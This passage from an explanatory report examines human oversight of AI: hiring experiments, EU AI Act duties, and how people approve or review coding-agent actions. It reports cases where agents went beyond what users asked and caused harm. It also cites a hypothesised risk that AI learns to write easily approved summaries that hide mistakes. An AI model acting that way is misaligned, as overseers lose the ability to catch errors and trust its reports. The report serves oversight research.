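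The researchers first asked 528 members of the public to act as applicants. They measured each applicant's performance at work by giving them five minutes to do as many sums as they could. They measured how reliably each applicant would repay a loan by lending them an amount worth about €4.30, which then tripled, and letting them choose how much to pay back.

The researchers trained AI models to predict these results. The "generic" models used the applicants' gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out both, which reduced accuracy from about 91% to 84.5%.

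The 1,411 professionals then chose between two applicants, twelve times in a row. About a third had no AI, a third had a fair model and a third had a generic one. They saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. Those with an AI also saw its grade for each characteristic and an overall grade. The researchers warned the generic group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

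Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. The fair model removed the bias against men but did not reduce the nationality bias. With the generic model, they discriminated against women and Italians. Gaudeul and colleagues found that the professionals were no more likely to follow the fair models than the discriminatory ones.

Yet the overseers did not follow either kind closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The JRC's policy unit emphasised different parts of this result in its two summaries. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that the overseers largely ignored the AI's advice, while EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

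Both can be true, because a weak influence that always pushes in the same direction can change the overall result. Suppose 1,000 employers each choose between a man and a woman who are equally suitable, and 480 choose the man. An AI then recommends the man to all of them, and 550 choose him. The employers have overridden the AI 450 times, which looks like vigorous oversight, but 70 more men have got the job.

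Gaudeul and colleagues describe the professionals' behaviour as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. This has some support, since most of the professionals would have earned more by always following the AI. The researchers also say that people overrode the fair models to suit their own prejudices. The evidence for that is more mixed, because the professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices just as much when they had no AI.

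The professionals had several of the abilities that Article 14 lists. They knew which facts the model used, could see how each one affected the grade and could reject any recommendation, but the discriminatory model still influenced them. An organisation could therefore give its staff most of what the article requires and still discriminate.

But this was a hard test of oversight. The professionals saw the same few facts as the AI and got no training and no feedback on their choices. The discriminatory models were also more accurate, so people had a financial reason to follow them. A real recruiter can read a candidate's answers, and her employer can face legal action for discrimination.

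In interviews afterwards, 13 of the participants said they saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even when these conflicted with their own idea of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Giving staff the authority to override the AI, as Article 26 requires, may therefore achieve little if they think their managers want them to follow its recommendations.

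HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which people deferred more. Participants chose three of five candidates to interview, and their choices reflected the racial bias of simulated AI recommendations. The difference between the two experiments suggests that an agency cannot assume its own staff will behave like the participants in either one.

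*AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, described an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation and several rounds of practice. Article 14 of the Act requires that a person be able to oversee the system, but it does not require anyone to check how often that person notices a mistake.

### Evidence before adoption

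Green's alternative, which he calls institutional oversight, would require an agency to justify in writing why it needs an algorithm for a decision. It would also require evidence that human oversight works before the agency could use the system. He thinks an agency should not use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights, suits the decision badly or is untrustworthy, even if a person reviews its output. He does not want to ban government algorithms or remove the people who review them.

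The agency would also have to show that the algorithm improves its staff's decisions and that its proposed form of oversight works. It would then publish its case, and could use the algorithm only after public review and democratic approval. Green would put the burden of proof on the agency rather than on the claimants harmed by its mistakes.

The agency might try out the fraud score on old files and find that caseworkers cancel few of the wrong flags. Under Article 14, the agency's managers could order more training and start using the score. Under Green's proposal, they would have to wait until they had evidence that the training worked.

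If the software would reduce the number of wrongful suspensions, each month's delay leaves some people without money they are entitled to. Suppose that a good score would prevent 50 wrongful suspensions a month and that a trial takes six months. Trialling a good score would then allow 300 wrongful suspensions that it could have prevented. Suppose also that a bad score would cause 50 extra wrongful suspensions a month and that the agency would take two years to notice. A trial that reveals the problem before the agency adopts the score would prevent 1,200. On these figures, the trial is worthwhile if there is more than a one-in-five chance that the score is bad.

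The calculation leaves out the cost of the trial, which a small town may struggle to afford. Agencies could share results, but caseloads and changes in the software can affect how well people review its output, so evidence from one office may not apply to another. A public vote can also become a formality if few people read the documents. Green's proposal also subjects algorithms to a test that an agency's existing practices never had to pass, even if its caseworkers make many mistakes without software.

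Another objection is that approving a system in advance does not give individual claimants a hearing. The trial may show that the fraud score works well for 95% of claimants, but a woman whose brother uses her address needs somebody to listen to her explanation. *Better Together?* lists both accountability and the correction of errors as reasons for human oversight. Green's proposal allows for a person to hear such explanations but does not guarantee one, and the agency might persuade the public that it no longer needs one.

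### Naming the person's role

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) complain instead, in *Humans in the Loop*, that lawmakers often notice something an algorithm does badly and add a person to make up for it, without asking how the two will work together. They call this the MABA-MABA trap, after lists of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". A person may be better than software at understanding unusual circumstances but may not use that skill if her job is to approve 300 flags a day.

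They propose regulating the person and the machine as one system and stating what the person is there to do. Several of the roles they list would fit the caseworker, but each would require the agency to do something different.

| Role | What the caseworker would need |
|---|---|
| Correct errors | Records that the score did not use, and time to read them |
| Keep the service going if the software fails | Regular practice at assessing claims without a score |
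| Justify the decision | The actual reasons for the flag, in terms she can explain |
| Protect the claimant's dignity | A conversation with the claimant before payments stop |
| Slow the process down | A limit on how many suspensions she can approve in a day |
| Answer for the outcome | Enough power over the outcome to make blame fair |

An agency that promises only "human oversight" can claim all these benefits without providing any. If it has to specify the caseworker's role, a claimant or a regulator can check whether she has what she needs to perform it. Crootof and colleagues criticised the Act's 2021 draft as an example of how not to regulate. The final text does give oversight the purpose of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but this is too broad for a caseworker to know whether her job is to find errors or to listen to claimants.

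They look to railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as models, where regulators consider the technology, the people and the organisation together. This could mean setting staffing levels and working hours as well as rules for the software. This approach would be expensive, and the comparison is limited because a reactor operates for decades and its failures are hard to miss, while a benefits agency may update its software every few months and never learn that it wrongly stopped someone's benefits. Regulators would need specialists in each field, and they might approve changes too slowly.

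Roles can also conflict. A caseworker who spends an hour listening to one claimant has less time to look for errors in other files. The agency could have one team check flags and another hear claimants, but it would then have to make sure that the second team could reverse the first team's decisions. Regulating the whole system also risks making it easier for each manager to say that the system failed and that nobody in particular was at fault. Naming who is responsible for each part would reduce that risk.

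The two proposals work better together. The agency will find it hard to collect the evidence Green calls for until it has said what the caseworker is supposed to do, and it won't know whether the caseworker can do it without testing. Where the decision can cut off someone's income, the agency should also guarantee a hearing, whatever the tests show about accuracy.

### What an agency could measure

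The agency can find the catch rate by mixing old cases with known answers into the caseworkers' normal work. Suppose it plants 100 cases in which the score wrongly flagged an honest claimant and 100 in which the score rightly flagged a fraudulent one. If the caseworkers cancel 35 of the wrong flags and 8 of the right ones, their catch rate among flagged cases is 35% and their wrongful override rate is 8%.

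Suppose also that only 40% of the score's real flags are right. The results for 1,000 real flags would be roughly as follows.

| | Flag was wrong | Flag was right |
|---|---|---|
| Flags from the score | 600 | 400 |
| Cancelled by a caseworker | 210 | 32 |
| Still in force after review | 390 | 368 |

The review cuts the number of mistakes from 600 to 422, but 390 honest people still lose their payments. An agency that reported only the improvement would leave out the more important question of whether to use such a score at all.

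The planted cases have to resemble real ones, because caseworkers who recognise them may check more carefully than usual. They may also do so if errors become much more common. The cases must not affect any real claimant's payments. If caseworkers catch 35 of 100 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 44%. With only ten planted errors per caseworker, the agency can assess the office as a whole but cannot fairly rank its staff.

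To assess real overrides, the agency could have a second caseworker decide a random sample of flagged cases without seeing the score or the first decision. The sample should include cases where the first caseworker agreed with the score, so that the agency can also find cases where the caseworker was wrong to agree. The agency should also compare results by gender and nationality, because in the JRC experiment the number of overrides did not reveal that the discriminatory model had changed who was chosen. Checking a random sample of claimants with low scores would show how much fraud the software misses, but the agency would need to weigh that against the burden of checking people it has no reason to suspect.

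Time per case is easier to measure. An average of six minutes could mean that every file gets six minutes, or that one in ten gets an hour and the rest get nothing. The agency should look at the spread of review times and at whether the caseworker opened the documents. A very short review, such as the 1.2 seconds alleged at Cigna, is good evidence that the caseworker did not assess the case, but a long review does not prove that she did.

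Article 26 requires deployers to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. These logs may show the software's score but not what the caseworker read, so the agency would have to record that separately. Six months may also be too short. Nick van Terheyden waited seven months for an outside reviewer to overturn Cigna's denial, and an agency that kept its logs only for the legal minimum could have deleted them by then.

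## People approving the actions of AI agents

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that plans a task and carries it out step by step using other software. A coding agent, for example, can search a project's files, edit them, run commands and test the result. Many agents ask the user to approve actions before taking them, which puts the user in the loop for each of those actions. A programmer who works with an agent may have to make dozens or hundreds of decisions a day, while a caseworker who reviews fraud scores makes one per claimant.

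Reviewing a stream of actions is harder than reviewing a score. Each action depends on earlier ones, so a command that looks harmless may do damage because of a file the agent changed ten minutes before. Some actions are irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a file, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, warns that emergency stops and rollbacks may not work against them. The user also relies heavily on the agent's own account of its actions, whereas a loan officer reviewing a score has an application form that the scoring system did not write. Careful checks also delay the task the user wants finished.

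### What an approval prompt shows

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a manual mode in which it can read files freely but needs approval to edit them or to run shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. Suppose a developer asks it to fix the checkout page of an online shop. The agent reads the relevant files and proposes an edit, which she approves. It then wants to run the project's tests, so it stops and shows her a prompt. In the example that Anthropic gives in its documentation, the prompt contains:

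- a heading that identifies the action as a shell command;
- a short description, "Run the test suite";
- the command itself, "npm test";
- the question "Do you want to proceed?" with four possible answers.

When the agent asks to run a command, the user can approve it, approve it and not be asked about that command again, approve it and switch to "auto mode", or refuse. In auto mode, an automated check reviews the agent's actions in the user's place. According to Anthropic, choosing not to be asked again lets the agent run that command in that project permanently, whereas the same choice for file edits lasts until the session ends.

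Three of the four answers let the command run, and two of those also reduce the number of later prompts. The command is better evidence than the description, but it runs whatever tests the project's files contain, and the agent may have just edited those files. The developer has to remember or reread any earlier edits to know what she is approving. Anthropic tells users that they are responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands before approving them.

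### How many dangerous commands people catch

Users accepted 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates do not prove that people have stopped checking, because most commands are probably safe. Similarly, loan officers can check a good score and still agree with it.

When the agent asks users to approve a plan instead of a single command, they reject it 39% of the time. Users may reject a safe plan because it is not what they wanted, so the rejection rates for plans and single commands do not measure how much attention users pay. The rates do show that users are willing to disagree with the agent when they have an opinion about its proposal.

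To measure directly how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode. The results below include Anthropic's published figures and numbers calculated from them.

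| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode caught 89%. The testers blocked only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed, so using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

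Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers had no project of their own to protect, and a developer who could lose her company's data might be more careful. The comparison also leaves out how many harmless commands each side would have blocked. In earlier tests on its employees' work, Anthropic found that auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. The company acknowledged that someone who carefully checks every action might be less safe with auto mode.

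Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Because all these sessions had been flagged, the percentages do not measure the risk in ordinary sessions. The comparison could also be misleading if the systems flag the two kinds of session for different reasons. For example, flagging many harmless auto mode sessions would lower the auto mode percentage.

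Since 14 August 2026, auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans, unless the user had already chosen another setting. In October, Anthropic announced that most of its other apps would follow. Auto mode moves the user from in the loop to on the loop for most actions.

### Fatigue or better supervision?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code's longest uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The Decoder reports that new users let the agent run without any approval prompts in about 20% of sessions, and highly experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

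One explanation is that users get tired of clicking "yes" after several hundred sessions and turn the prompts off. Anthropic thinks it more likely that users change their strategy. Someone who has learned what the agent does well may sensibly let it work and step in when something goes wrong, much as a manager stops checking every email from a reliable employee.

The interruptions give some support to the second explanation, since a user who had stopped paying attention would have little reason to interrupt. But once a user turns off the prompts, the agent no longer asks before acting, so interrupting is the main way left to correct it. Interruptions could therefore rise even if she pays less attention overall. She may also interrupt because she has changed her mind about the task. Showing that monitoring works would require data on how often users stop a harmful action in time.

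For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents, in July and August 2025. The developers rarely monitored an agent while it worked. They put more effort into setting limits and agreeing on a plan beforehand, and into reviewing the result afterwards.

The developers also took shortcuts when they reviewed the result. Some assumed the agent had followed the plan, or that code must be correct if it passed the tests. Others skimmed the changes, or trusted the agent because they did not know the programming language. One had released a feature in a language they had not known a month earlier, and said the lines "looked legit". Another felt more confident when two agents agreed, which may be the same mistake radiologists made when they treated an AI's opinion as independent of their own. But one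 developer read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how the code worked.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most gave their agents small tasks that left little to watch. Longer tasks could make monitoring more useful, but also more tiring. The interviews suggest a third explanation for the approval figures, which is that developers put less effort into checking individual commands and more into checking the plan and the finished code. This would fit the high rejection rate for plans. The strategy is reasonable for mistakes that can wait until the finished code is reviewed, but a command that deletes a database takes effect before that review.

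Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, similarly argues that users can steer an agent beforehand, monitor it while it works or audit it afterwards, but that each practice has its own limits.

### Reviewing twice as much code

Companies usually have another check before new code goes into use. A developer submits a proposed set of changes, called a pull request, and a colleague reviews it before it joins the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies what happened to this check at a software company whose chief technology officer wanted to double each engineer's output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

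The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers attribute only part of this increase to AI. Their main estimate is that AI raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. The company's total number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by half.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | Later |
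|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged into the shared code | 91% | 85% |

For every 100 pull requests at the company before the increase, there were later about 310. The number with a written comment from a reviewer rose from about 39 to 65, and the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99. The typical reviewer approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment, while her commented reviews stayed at about three a month. This suggests that she spent less time on each review, though a reviewer who approves without a comment may still have read the code.

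He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality once there was less review. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after one of their AI-written changes. One might have expected more problems if review had been preventing many serious mistakes.

These results can show that the company did not quickly have to undo a much larger share of its code, but not that the remaining review was good. Somebody has to notice a mistake before anyone can revert it, and fewer people were reading the code. A security flaw may stay hidden for years, and code that works today may be hard to change later. The merge rate is even weaker evidence of good review, because a high rate can mean that the code is good or that reviewers accept too much. The rate also drifted down, although He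 and colleagues describe it as essentially flat.

The stable revert rate has at least three possible explanations. AI reviewers may have caught the mistakes that people used to catch, human reviewers may never have caught many, or the damage may not have appeared yet. The company could help tell these apart by planting faults, like the test cases suggested for the benefits agency, and removing them before release.

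The evidence does not suggest that people review AI-written code less carefully than human-written code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, those labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to a final decision. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from four of five agents also received more comments on average than people's, although they were merged faster. *On Autopilot?* (2026), by contrast, found that most open-source pull requests made by people with AI were closed without explicit review.

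*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, across 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects, pull requests with signs of AI use were typically about eight percentage points less likely to get a human review. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people accounted for it. Human review can still stop a harmful change. The UK AI Security Institute reported a 2026 test in which a human maintainer rejected an agent's harmful code.

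### How agents may weaken their overseers

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the way companies design agents makes people worse at overseeing them. An agent produces plans, explanations and results faster than its user can read them, so she copes by approving quickly. Like the operators of the automated plants Bainbridge described, she also loses practice and knows less about the state of the project when the next request for approval arrives.

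They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval to train or evaluate AI systems. If a tired user approves a confident summary without checking it, the developer may count that as a success. Later versions could then learn to write summaries that are easy to approve, even if those summaries make mistakes harder to find.

The catch rate fell during Anthropic's test sessions, which supports the first part of the argument but does not show a lasting loss of skill. The evidence from medicine on lasting loss is mixed. Mitchell and colleagues present the feedback loop as a risk and do not claim to have observed it.

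| Problem | Proposal |
|---|---|
| The user adopts the agent's view before forming her own | She records her own decision first |
| Constant small prompts wear her out | The agent finishes a unit of work and shows her all the changes together |
| Nobody knows whether she still checks properly | Her employer plants known errors and gives her a break or training if she misses them |
| She loses practice | She regularly does the same work without AI |
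| She benefits when the agent's work goes through | Someone else reviews it |

They also want employers to remove targets that discourage careful review. The company that He and colleagues studied measured success by the number of merged pull requests, so a reviewer who delayed bad code lowered that number.

Mitchell and colleagues do not test these proposals, and some have obvious drawbacks. Monitoring how long people take over each review is a form of workplace surveillance, and staff may learn only to look careful. Showing a batch of changes at the end gives the reviewer more context, but it comes too late to stop the agent from sending an email or deleting a file.

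One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks the person to authorise actions while its plan is still unfolding. The difference is real, but people may still adapt. Developers who put their effort into plans and tests have already done so to some extent, though it is still unknown whether they catch the errors that matter.

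### Fixed limits instead of prompts

A company can also restrict what the agent can do, so that fewer actions need approval. A developer can run the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment without access to other files or the internet, and write rules that forbid particular actions. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, such rules apply in every mode, even when the user has turned off the approval prompts. An employer can go further and deny the agent access to its customer database.

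Fatigue does not weaken fixed limits, and they let people save their attention for a few important decisions. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions, 190 of which affect only a spare copy of the project. The worst result of those 190 is some lost work, so the developer needs to see prompts only for the other ten. But fewer prompts would not be enough if she missed dangerous commands as often as Anthropic's testers, who missed about five in six even early in a session. The limits would still have to prevent the worst outcomes without relying on her.

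The main drawback of limits is that somebody has to set them and keep them up to date. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but demanding to maintain, because each new capability needs configuring and some tasks require network access. Users may also remove limits that get in their way. In the company's August figures, 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Limits also don't prevent bad work that stays within them. If an agent makes a checkout page charge the wrong tax, it has broken no rule, and only a test or a reviewer will find the mistake.

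Fixed limits also give more responsibility to the people who decide what the agent can access. They can spend a week making and testing that decision, whereas a developer approving a command may have only a few seconds and may already have answered 50 prompts. She would still be responsible for approving something she could see was dangerous, but an employer that gave the agent permission to delete customer records could not reasonably treat her approval as its main safeguard.

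Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. An employer could give that job to someone who has not spent the day working with the agent, and show them the exact change as well as the agent's summary of it.
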